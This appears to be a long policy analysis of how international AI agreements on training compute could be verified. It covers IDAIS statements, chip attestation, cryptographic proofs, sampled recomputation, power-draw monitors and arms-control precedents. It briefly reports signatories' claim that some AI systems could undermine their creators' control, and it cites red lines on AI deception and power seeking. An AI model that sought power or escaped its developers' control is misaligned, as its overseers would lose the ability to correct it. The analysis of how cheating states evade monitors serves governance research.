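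"Verifiable" could carry either meaning of verification. The international body suggests that states would check one another, but if it mainly standardised tests, each developer could still run them itself. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls the proposal "global verifiable behavioral red lines". If the lines are defined by behaviour, they all now resemble Beijing's rule on power seeking, the kind that is hardest to check from outside. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, thought that much of it echoed earlier ones. It identified greater urgency as the new element, because the signatories now said that some existing systems could undermine their creators' control and were inclined to do so.

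The London meeting of April 2026 addressed criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. The signatories of its statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reprints in full, asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities. A model above those thresholds would have to undergo testing before release, and its developer might have to delay the release. The signatories wanted this in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", but did not say whether the compact would bind states to one another or only developers to their own governments.

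The word "verification" appears in the London text only for checking users' identities and for "formal verification" of software, which means proving mathematically that code meets its specification. Neither involves checking on a rival state. The omission makes some sense for a threat that the United States and China share. However, a promise to delay releases would raise a treaty verification problem, because a government that made its companies wait would want to know whether companies in the other country were also waiting. The London signatories wanted each leading AI country to develop its own capacity to evaluate models, so each would have to decide whether to believe the other's results.

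A red line can be hard to apply without a test, as the London statement also shows. Its signatories wrote that some AI systems could now carry out offensive cyber operations that once took specialists weeks. Such systems must be close to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks and may have crossed it, but nobody can say for certain without a figure for "serious financial losses" or a test of autonomy. In Oxford, the scientists had wanted crossing a red line to mean immediate shutdown, but in London they asked for testing, restricted access and possible delays.

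| Question | Oxford, 2023 | Beijing, 2024 | Venice, 2024 | Shanghai, 2025 | London, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is limited? | Unregistered advanced models; red lines not defined | Five red lines | Beijing's red lines; powerful models without a safety case | Actions AI must never take | Release of models with dangerous cyber capabilities |
| At what threshold? | Capability, no level given | Compute or capability, no figure | Early-warning capability levels, not set | – | Cyber capability, for governments and developers to set |
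| Who declares? | Developers | Developers | Developers; perhaps states later | – | – |
| What evidence? | Audits, data-centre monitoring, incident tracking | Tests, quantitative guarantees, mathematical proofs | Safety cases, audits, audit trails, chip mechanisms | Evaluations, red-teaming, monitoring | Tests before release, misuse monitoring |
| Who gets access? | Independent auditors | International auditors, to national rules | Auditors, to staff, systems and records | Outside assessors | National authorities; vetted defenders |
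| Which secrets stay protected? | – | – | Privacy-preserving methods, secrets not named | – | Users' privacy |
| How likely and how fast is detection? | – | – | – | – | – |
| Who settles disputes? | National regulators judge developers | – | – | – | – |

A dash in the table means no answer. The Shanghai column is based on summaries of the Shanghai statement. Most entries describe a government or an auditor checking a company. The clearest exceptions are the audit of national rules in the Beijing statement and the declarations of training runs in the Venice statement.

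### More detail on tools in Singapore

A research agenda can go into more detail than a joint statement. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Casper, Mindermann et al.) discusses hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are chip features that can report on or restrict how people use the chips. The note for policymakers lists them among the priorities that apply to every policy area. Companies "or even state actors" could use them to prove that they are keeping commitments.

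The main passages are in the sections on control and societal resilience. The writers propose combining chips' signed reports with confidential computing, which keeps a cloud provider from seeing what its customers run. The customer would decide whether to share a report. Together, these passages answer the questions about evidence, access and protected secrets for a single mechanism, which none of the IDAIS statements does.

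But a customer who can choose whether to share a report will not share one about a hidden training run. The mechanism can therefore support an honest declaration but cannot show that it is complete. The writers also assume "trusted hardware", although agreeing on which hardware to trust is a large part of the problem for two rivals. In the section on societal resilience, they acknowledge that adversaries can get around most methods of monitoring how people use AI.

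They also call internal use of models a potential barrier to international agreements, because developers use their most capable models internally first, where outsiders may not know about them. This problem applies to any agreement about releasing models. They suggest research into secure systems that would inform outside authorities when internal use passed a regulatory threshold, but they do not give the threshold.

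They also do not specify which commitments the chips would help to prove. The document is "not a policy document", so it would be unfair to expect a procedure for settling disputes. But it still lists defining "clear, operationalizable red lines" as a research priority, more than two years after the Beijing meeting. All four founders of IDAIS sit on the document's steering committee, so they presumably know that the Beijing lines are not yet precise enough to use.

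### Ideas from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua is meant to explore policy ideas rather than issue demands. In the podcast conversation that Brookings published in July 2026, Edelman and his colleague Ryan Hass looked back on the meetings without mentioning verification. Podcasts rarely cover inspection protocols, so the omission is weak evidence about what participants discussed in private. It does suggest that the dialogue's leaders would not describe their work to the public as verification.

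Edelman commented on a proposal he had heard at a UN conference in Geneva for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. He called it a powerful idea with great clarity. But he doubted that international organisations could keep up with the technology, and he noted that the private sector developed AI, with help from universities, so no state has a monopoly on it. This matters for deciding who makes declarations and who gets access. Two governments that promised each other inspections might also have to compel dozens of companies to admit the inspectors.

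His Chinese counterpart has been no more specific about verification. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, Xiao (2026) set three aims for the official US–China talks: managing shared risks, building technical confidence, and preventing competition over AI from leading to a crisis. Building technical confidence might be a first step towards verification, or the two sides might settle for it instead.

Dong Ting, who writes for the same Tsinghua centre, was more specific. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong wanted scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to work out which capabilities need testing, what evidence developers should provide before deployment, and how independent checks could avoid exposing model weights or trade secrets. These are the same as, or close to, three of the yardstick's eight questions. But the article is one person's opinion, and no American counterpart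 signed it.

### Did the statements become more specific?

Between 2023 and 2026, the IDAIS statements became more specific about agreements between states until Venice in September 2024, and then less specific. The Oxford statement included almost nothing that one state could use to check another. The Beijing statement added an audit of national rules, and the Venice statement added declarations of training runs and three possible sources of evidence. The main proposal in the Shanghai statement had "verifiable" in its name but, judging by the summaries, the statement added little about how to verify anything, and the London statement left the subject out.

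The proposals for checking companies were more specific. London's thresholds would carry defined consequences and legal force, which is more than Oxford's registration scheme had. The Singapore document also gives more detail on tools than any IDAIS statement. That comparison is uneven, though, because the Singapore document is a research agenda of several dozen pages and the Oxford statement is only about 450 words long.

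These statements and the Singapore agenda are most detailed about what engineers might build. None of them proposes a numerical threshold for training compute, a tolerable level of undetected cheating, or a way to settle a dispute between two states.

### Is vagueness a fault in a short statement?

There are good reasons for the statements to leave out specifics. A consensus statement is meant to bring a subject to the attention of officials and funders, and people from rival countries have to be able to sign it after a few days together. Including a specific number would have made agreement harder, and a threshold set in 2024 might have looked foolish by 2026. Many of the verification methods also did not exist yet, and nobody can write inspection rules for a chip before it is designed, so the Venice signatories asked for research.

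Some of the detail came later. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the Shanghai meeting, published a risk management framework with Concordia AI the same month. According to Concordia AI, the framework sets red lines and early-warning indicators for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and deception. In an accompanying report, researchers tested 18 models against them. The overlap with the Beijing list is large, but it does not prove that the Beijing statement caused the work. The work is also system verification, since the researchers tested models they had access to.

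Dong (2025) is less patient with repeated agreement on generalities, complaining in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that experts had identified shared risks at "conference after conference" and that their apparent consensus hid a deeper problem. An agenda must eventually lead to work on the hard parts, so it should at least name them.

The defence's main weakness is that it excuses the scientists for not answering the eight questions, but not for leaving some of them out. Even the shortest statement had room to say that states must decide how quickly they need to learn about a hidden training run, and saying so requires neither a finished chip nor a number. Without that sentence, a funder guided by the Venice statement would know to pay for methods that preserve privacy, but not whether a method that catches half of all violations within a year is good enough to fund.

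## What would hardware security engineers and cryptographers add?

Suppose the two states in the running case agree to declare every training run above 10^26 operations. Nobody can see an operation from outside a data centre, so an engineer would start by turning the number into chips and days. The running case's chips, at 10^15 operations a second and 40 per cent use, each do 4 × 10^14 a second, so the threshold comes to:

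10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A 90-day run therefore needs about 32,000 chips. A state willing to wait a year would need only about 8,000, and a smaller site is easier to hide.

The engineer would also ask what counts as an operation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the peak speed of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, as 19.5 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers and 624 trillion on less precise 8-bit numbers. The second figure is 32 times the first, so two states could agree on how long a training run lasted and still disagree about whether it exceeded a compute limit. A US executive order that temporarily required companies to report runs above 10^26 operations partly resolved this ambiguity by counting both integer and floating-point operations.

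### A threshold that ages

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier, and an agreement with a threshold of 10^26 operations would have given a rival no warning of them.

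The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because clusters too small to monitor may soon be big enough to matter. Another user replied that the disclosure covers most of the models, not all, so Anthropic's largest may still have passed 10^26. Even so, the threshold would miss a lot, and it will miss more as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 32,000 chips today would take 8,000 in two years.

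The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that domestic rules apply above 10^25 operations, if the developer also earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A run of that size needs only about 3,200 chips for 90 days, so inspectors would have many more sites to watch. The financial tests exempt small companies, but they would not help much in an agreement between states, since a secret government laboratory has no revenue and does not publish its budget.

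Another remedy is to measure something closer to capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Loss also raises a different verification problem, because measuring it requires running the model, whereas an inspector can estimate compute from chips and electricity. An engineer would probably keep compute as the measure and ask the two states to review the limit every year.

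### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide verification into two tasks. Monitors have to check that the computing a state declares is what the state says it is, and that there is no undeclared computing at known or hidden data centres. A state that cheats will exploit the weaker check, so even an excellent method for examining declared runs is little use if nobody is looking for undeclared ones. The second task is the important one in the running case.

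Many of the people working on both tasks met in San Francisco on 17 May 2026, at a workshop on the Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD), held alongside a leading academic conference on computer security. The organisers were the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and FAR.AI, regular IDAIS signatory Adam Gleave's organisation. More than 100 researchers and engineers came, according to FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The speakers listed on the event page, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), include the cryptographer Ari Juels of Cornell Tech and Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute, who works on detecting physical tampering with chips. Participants discussed five kinds of tool that could help with the running case.

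### Signed reports from the chips

Remote attestation begins in the factory, where the manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and certifies the matching public key. When the chip starts up, it computes a hash of each piece of software before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes, so the owner can't reuse an old signed report. The verifier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.

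Confidential computing encrypts a program's memory while it runs. Combined with remote attestation, it can show that nobody has tampered with the code and that the chip has loaded the expected model. If the approved software also counts operations, the attestation report could support a declaration about the size of a run. The report reveals very little, since the verifier sees only hashes and the totals the two sides have agreed to share.

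Anyone who relies on a chip's signed report has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and how they protect the keys, because whoever holds the keys can sign a false report. A bank renting cloud servers may accept that, but Washington would not rely on a Chinese manufacturer's assurances about a Chinese data centre, and Beijing might suspect that an American chip does more than its published design allows.

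The inspected state also keeps the chips in its own buildings. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current products offer only limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, so the chips would need enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it. Participants discussed open hardware designs that both sides could inspect. But a published design is reassuring only if the finished chip matches it, and Baker and colleagues list checking that match from a scan of the chip as an unsolved problem.

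Companies already sell processors with these features, so attestation seems closer to ready than the other four tools. But the weights of frontier models take up several terabytes, and current systems typically cannot handle training or running them at scale. The Venice signatories named mechanisms on AI chips as a source of evidence, and a hardware engineer in the room would have asked whose chips they meant.

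### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier rely on mathematics and the software that implements it instead of trusting a manufacturer. The developer commits to the model's weights by publishing a short string that it could not later match to different weights. The developer then translates the computation into a very large set of equations and condenses them into a proof. The verifier checks the proof with a test that a false claim would almost certainly fail.

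According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, and producing it is the bottleneck. *ZKTorch* (2025) presented a system that could prove the results of many kinds of model on a single server. For a small language model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), *DiFR* (2025) puts the system's proving time at about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of one). At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take two months.

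Proofs have since become much faster. *Sable* (November 2026) reports proofs for a model with 32 billion parameters on a single graphics chip. One proof took 92 seconds for a workload labelled "1 × 4K", which probably means one text of about 4,000 tokens. The first proof on a new machine took 1,530 seconds, mostly because the software had to compile. These times are not directly comparable with the 2025 results, partly because ZKTorch ran on an ordinary processor. More importantly, Sable's developers have not yet built the mode that hides private data, which is the feature two rival states would want it for.

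Given any impressive speed figure, a cryptographer would check what the method assumes and what its proofs reveal. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its method with an earlier system, zkLLM, which needed 388 seconds to prove one computation by a 7-billion-parameter model. The new method takes milliseconds because it replaces cryptographic assumptions with an assumption about how neural networks behave. Its proofs also contain some of the model's weights and internal values. A state guarding its best model would object to that disclosure, though a company checking its cloud provider might not.

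These figures are all for inference (using a finished model), but the running case is about training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a certificate for the outcome of training a language model. The certificate takes 41 to 59 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. It is fast because it certifies the result, while some earlier systems had to prove each step. A declaration also needs a count of operations, and research groups at the AViD workshop were still discussing how to prove that count.

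Full proofs of a frontier run would remain infeasible even after a large further improvement. If proving took only ten times as much computation as the training itself, a run at the threshold would need another 29 million chip-days, or 320,000 chips for 90 days. A cryptographer would also first ask what exactly the proof should state. A developer could in principle prove that a particular run used fewer than 10^26 operations, but no speed-up would let it prove that it had made no other runs, because that claim covers every chip in the country.

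### Running a sample again

Recomputation takes less computing power because it checks only part of the work. The operator keeps a log of what its chips did, including the code, the data, and copies of the model saved along the way. It commits to each entry soon afterwards so it cannot rewrite the log later. The verifier picks entries at random, has them rerun on computers both sides trust, and compares the results.

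A short formula gives the number of checks. If a fraction f of the log is false, a random check misses the false part with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching the cheat is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of the log is false, about 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. If 10 per cent is false, 29 are enough.

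The value of f for a given hidden run depends on how much computing the state does in total. A state with about 80,000 of the chips in the running case performs roughly 10^27 operations a year, so a hidden run of 10^26 operations makes 10 per cent of its log false. With 800,000 chips, the same run makes 1 per cent false. The size of the log matters only through its effect on f, and 300 checks are very few for a log that covers billions of chip-hours. Of the five tools, this one probably gives the most assurance for the effort it takes. AI scientists in a dialogue could have put the formula in a statement without knowing anything about chip design.

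The formula assumes that a check always recognises a false entry. If a check recognises only half of them, 600 checks are needed instead of 300. Honest entries can also fail to match, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. If that happened to 1 per cent of honest entries, 300 checks would produce about three false alarms, and somebody would have to decide whether to believe the operator's explanation. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype at the AViD workshop that deals with this problem for inference, and *DiFR* covers the same problem.

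The checks also need somewhere to run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a trusted data centre that would report only whether the declared work was correct. But a state would have to send its code, data and weights to a building that its rival had helped to secure, and the paper warns that governments might one day guard this information as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. Although recomputation is mathematically simple and can use existing chips, two states would first have to agree on the data centre.

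The formula also assumes that the log is complete, and this assumption matters more than the others. A state could log every declared run perfectly, pass all 300 checks, and still train its most dangerous model on undeclared chips, which the formula does not cover.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, show how hard it is to get a complete and accurate log even from a company that has agreed to keep one. In their scheme, companies would publish how they divide their computing between research on new capabilities and everything else. Each entry would record who ran the work, on what kind of chip, for how long, and with which model and data, and an outside auditor would check the totals. Dean and Larsen think a company under strong pressure to cheat could defeat this basic version, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That may be good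 enough to slow a company's research, but for the state with 800,000 chips, 6 per cent is 48,000 chips, which could finish a run at the threshold in about 60 days.

Auditors could catch gaps in a log by monitoring the cluster's data cables. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would record hashes of all the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash. This is meant to make it infeasible to send out the results of an undisclosed run through those cables. The design splits the light in optical fibres, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The taps would make the log of a known site much more convincing,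 but they would not help anyone find an undisclosed site.

### Measuring the electricity

Verifiers can use their own instruments to measure how much power a chip draws. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models, in training and in use (inference), and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Software trained on the recordings could tell training, inference and other work apart with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not encountered before. Training stands out because the chip briefly draws less power during the step that updates the model's weights.

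They then played the operator and tried to disguise training as inference. Detection stayed high against most disguises but fell sharply against one until they added a rule aimed at the update step. The disguises also cut the operator's training speed by between 28 and 69 per cent, which is useful because a hidden run that takes twice as long leaves more time for other methods to detect it.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a monitor that learned what the declared work looks like, rather than what forbidden training looks like, and raised an alarm at anything different. It caught all 188 hidden episodes of training in a day of recordings, typically after three seconds. It is the first tool discussed here that could give a warning during a run.

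A security engineer would then ask how the monitor fails. If the verifier forgets to record one kind of declared work, the monitor raises constant alarms and everybody knows something is wrong. If the operator interferes while the verifier records what normal work looks like, the monitor can miss hidden training and show no sign of trouble. Kimpson calls these loud and silent failures. The verifier can expose some silent failures, but not all, by feeding the monitor known training and checking whether it reacts.

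False alarms would also multiply at scale. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work on one chip. If each of 32,000 chips had a monitor with the same error rate, inspectors would get about 87,000 alarms a day. One alarm is far too few to estimate a rate from, and a real system would combine signals from many chips. Still, a result that seems excellent for one chip can be useless for a data centre. Machine learning researchers who do not build monitoring systems might not think to make this calculation.

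Recognising training is easier than measuring how much of it took place. Kimpson and colleagues start from a simple equation:

power = (energy per operation × operations per second) + overhead

The meter shows only total energy use. On an A100, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold with the format and values of the numbers, both of which the operator controls. The same reading can therefore correspond to very different amounts of computing.

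They calculated the most hidden computing that a perfect meter could fail to rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in its declared number format. In the worst case that share is 1.16, which can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. Declared work fills 42 per cent of the machine's capacity, and the other 58 per cent, run at double speed, comes to 1.16. This is an upper bound that a real operator may not reach, but they also constructed a schedule that hides at least 0.41. If the verifier can impose further requirements, such as rerunning the declared work under the conditions it observed, the bound falls to 0.059.

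In the running case, 32,000 chips at full speed could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. A bound of 1.16 would allow nearly three hidden runs at the threshold, while a bound of 0.059 would allow about 1.5 × 10^25 hidden operations, well below the threshold. With 800,000 chips, however, even the tighter bound would allow more than three hidden runs at the threshold. The measurements come from one kind of chip, so the figures are only a guide, but a negotiator could already conclude that a power meter is much more useful alongside recomputation than alone.

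Sensors reveal less than logs, and a coarse signal can be an advantage when both sides worry about secrets. But a detailed enough recording can reveal a model's structure and even its weights. Gargiulo and Kulp found that accuracy hardly fell when they kept only one in 256 measurements, so two states might agree on a sensor too slow to reveal much else. The method depends mainly on trusting the meter and its installation, which requires access to the site. Prototypes exist for single chips, but nobody has yet shown that they work across a data centre.

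### Filling the memory

The last tool is the least developed. At the AViD workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined how memory challenge-response could help establish what a data centre is doing without replacing its hardware. The verifier sends a chip enough random data to fill its memory, then asks questions that the chip can answer quickly only if it has stored all the data. A prompt, correct answer shows that the memory had no room for anything else, such as a hidden model. The verifier could then allow the declared work to restart from a known state.

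The method leaks hardly anything, because the data is random and unrelated to the operator's work. It needs no secret key from the manufacturer, but the verifier has to know how much memory the chip has and be sure that the chip answers without help. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) traces software methods of this kind back to 2010 and finds that all of them up to 2019 assumed that the device was cut off from outside helpers. A later approach measures how long the reply takes, since a distant helper would answer too late.

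That research is not about AI chips, and the assumption is harder to meet in a data centre, where each chip is linked to thousands of others by the fast connections that make them good for training. Filling 32,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each would take about 2.6 petabytes of data, and the declared work would have to stop while the chips were being filled. An operator might accept a short interruption at random times, but someone would have to build the system and try to break it before either state could rely on it.

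### What happens to a vague sentence

A dialogue might produce a statement that "states should develop verification methods", which is easy to agree with but too vague to show what to build. Each question in the table adds a detail to that sentence.

| Question | Addition to the sentence |
|---|---|
| What exactly should the method establish? | "... to show that a state has declared every training run above an agreed size" |
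| Who has physical control of the chips? | "... even when the inspected state owns the chips and can open them" |
| Whose hardware must the verifier trust? | "... without relying on any device that only one side can inspect" |
| What may the verifier learn? | "... while revealing the size of a run but not its weights, data or code" |
| How do we know the log is complete? | "... and accounting for every chip at declared sites, with separate methods for finding hidden ones" |
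| What happens when the method fails? | "... and in such a way that failures are visible to the verifier" |
| How much cheating must it catch? | "... and with a 95 per cent chance of detection if 1 per cent of the log is false" |

The questions are similar to those on the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* page. The organisers asked, for example, how to detect large unreported training runs, how to check a sample of work when an operator is trying to manipulate the result, and how to build systems whose failures are detectable.

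Each addition also changes what a funder should pay for. When the inspected state owns the chips, building tamper-evident enclosures and outside sensors matters more than improving attestation software. Cable taps become a higher priority if the log has to be complete. The Venice signatories covered privacy and adversarial testing, but not physical control of the chips or the completeness of records, which hardware engineers would probably have raised first.

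Only the last addition needs a number about cheating, and the 95 per cent in it is just an example. An engineer can say that 300 checks give that probability of detecting cheating, and that 3,000 would give the same probability if the cheating were a tenth as large. Governments have to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable.

"Develop" is still the right verb, because Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. That effort would include installing special verification hardware and building a data centre that both sides have checked. Robert Trager is an IDAIS signatory and another author, Isabella Duan, works for the Safe AI Forum, so the organisers had easy access to this advice.

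Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful about the long run, but expect that states could evade the technical methods until research has advanced considerably. For hidden sites, they propose relying on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. These are the only layers of verification in their plan that states could use with relatively little preparation, and cryptographers and chip designers are not the right people to run them.

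## What would arms control negotiators add?

In the running case, two rival states promise to declare in advance every training run above 10^26 operations. So far, that promise is a single sentence. Negotiators of nuclear treaties have started with promises about as short and needed much more text to make them work. In START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, each side agreed to deploy no more than 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, carrying no more than 6,000 warheads. The treaty's Inspection Protocol alone is 74 pages long and covers inspection procedures, counting rules, initial declarations and how to monitor the perimeter of a missile factory.

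*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why inspection protocols are so long. Inspectors may do only what the protocol expressly allows, whereas most treaties leave states free to do whatever the text does not forbid. If two states forgot to mention power meters in an AI agreement, inspectors could not bring one into a data centre.

The report comes from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, which trains diplomats. One of its authors, Nikolai Sokov, took part in the START I negotiations for Moscow. Another, Laura Rockwood, was the main author of the 1997 model agreement that widened UN inspectors' access to nuclear sites.

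### What to count

START I limited warheads, but satellites cannot detect warheads and neither side wanted the other to inspect all of its warheads. So the negotiators counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and agreed on rules for how many warheads to attribute to each type. If a rule attributes ten warheads to a type of missile, fifty such missiles count as 500 warheads, even if some carry fewer. The total can differ from the real number, but both sides can calculate it from things they can check.

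A negotiator could treat operations the same way. The share of a chip's capacity in use is hard to measure, so the two states might agree to assume 40 per cent. A run would then pass the threshold at 2.9 million chip-days, however many operations the chips had performed. An operator who managed 60 per cent could complete a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations without declaring it. To prevent this, the states could assume that every chip works at full speed. The limit would fall to about 1.2 million chip-days, and an operator at 40 per cent would have to declare runs of only 4 × 10^25 operations. An engineer can calculate both errors, but the governments have to decide which one to accept.

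They would also need rules for whether work on one model counts as one run when several companies each do part of it, and for how much a new type of chip counts. Past treaties also tracked each missile from the day it entered the accounts until it was destroyed or converted. For AI, this would mean a register that tracks each chip from the factory or port to the scrapyard. The other side could then ask about a gap in the register before it knew of any hidden run.

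Negotiators also look at who gains from a definition. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) separates three aims states bring to such talks (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that policymakers usually pursue several at once. In the running case, the state with more chips will probably make more runs above any threshold, so it will reveal more than it learns. Its defence ministry will dwell on this imbalance, though scientists looking for common ground may not.

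### Who makes the declaration

As Edelman pointed out, private companies develop AI. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) argues that older arms control agreements are a poor template for AI, and gives this as its first reason. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had signed the IDAIS statement in Venice three months earlier, so at least one signatory had considered the comparison and had doubts.

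Asia Society objects more narrowly that an arms control approach "may prove to be unworkable" if official US–China talks concentrate on how to test and release frontier models, because so much money is at stake. Neither government put its arms control department in charge of the Geneva talks in 2024.

The commercial objection is strong for an agreement about releases, because delaying a product loses a company sales. It is weaker for the running case, since a company can declare a training run and still start it on schedule. Negotiators have also dealt with private industry before. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit civilian facilities, and the information that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) protects about civil nuclear plants is mostly commercial secrets, such as how a plant's process works. Usually, each government legally requires its companies to report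 to a national authority, and is itself responsible to other countries for their compliance. Daley proposes the same for AI laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters.

The chemical precedent is less encouraging about speed. Mayhew and colleagues report that regular inspections generally take place no more than three times in ten years, partly because of the cost and disruption. A 90-day training run could easily begin and end between two inspections.

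### Runs that nobody declares

Inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything listed is accurate, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. The IAEA learned the difference in Iraq, where its inspectors had mainly checked declared material at declared sites before a secret weapons programme came to light in 1991. Rockwood's model agreement, which followed, made states report on more of their nuclear industry, let inspectors go beyond declared facilities, and provided for multiple-entry visas so that a consulate could not hold up every visit. South Africa went further after dismantling its nuclear weapons, giving the IAEA access "any time, anywhere" so that inspectors could reconstruct what it had done.

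Negotiators of treaties between the superpowers put more weight on correctness, meaning whether the declared numbers, types and locations of weapons were right. The running case depends on completeness, so someone who has searched for undeclared nuclear work may be more useful to an AI dialogue than someone who negotiated missile limits. An organiser who looked only for "an arms control expert" could easily invite someone with the wrong experience.

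Missile negotiators do have some relevant tools. Several treaties allowed visits to suspect sites, where the weapons limited by the treaty were not supposed to be. In most of these treaties, the parties also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national means of monitoring, for example by deliberately hiding things. A similar promise not to disguise data centres would cost little, require no new technology and make some preparations for cheating count as violations.

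### Secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the two missiles looked the same from outside but had different warheads. Inspectors could tell them apart without opening them by using a detector to measure the neutrons coming from the warheads.

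The two sides had taken years to make such a visit possible. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of nearly any missile-related site at any time. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found that American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right to enter American factories. From 1986 the Americans asked for intrusive inspections at only one production plant. They also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. They knew that Moscow could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

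This is managed access, and it translates fairly well to a data centre. The host might close off a hall used for intelligence work if it could show in some other way that the chips inside were not training a large model. But arms control has not solved the harder versions of the problem. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to confirm that a container held weapons-grade plutonium without displaying the measurements. They never settled how inspectors could be sure that the equipment was genuine, a difficulty similar to the one engineers face over whose AI chips to trust. The project lost political support, and no treaty has yet used such a system on warheads.

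Fujimoto and Benz believe that current arms control is unprepared for AI. Inspectors depend on physical measurements that trained people can check against an objective standard, and no comparable measurement shows that a model will not do something harmful. Fujimoto and Benz write about military AI, such as a model that advises commanders in a crisis, but the objection applies equally to the Beijing red lines on deception and power seeking. It applies much less to the running case, because chips, cables and electricity are physical, and they describe computing power as something monitors can quantify and verify. They want AI researchers to take a leading role in the research, working with arms control experts, which suggests that a meeting of inspectors alone would do no better than a meeting of machine learning professors.

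### When is a deal possible at all?

Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely limit their arms, even when both sides would save money by doing so, because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but whatever else it reveals may help the monitoring state win a war or an arms race.

They express this as a game. In each period, a state that has promised not to arm can secretly try to do so at a cost *k*, and it succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitoring state detects the attempt with probability τ. Let *S* be the most that the deal can offer as a reward for keeping it, and *G* the gain from arming successfully compared with being caught. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the state keeps its promise if

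[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the reward it can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose that *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. Monitors then need to detect at least 22 per cent of attempts if λ is 0.1, and at least 63 per cent if λ is 0.2. Monitoring therefore has to be much better when a violation succeeds more quickly, which is a problem for an agreement about training runs that take three months.

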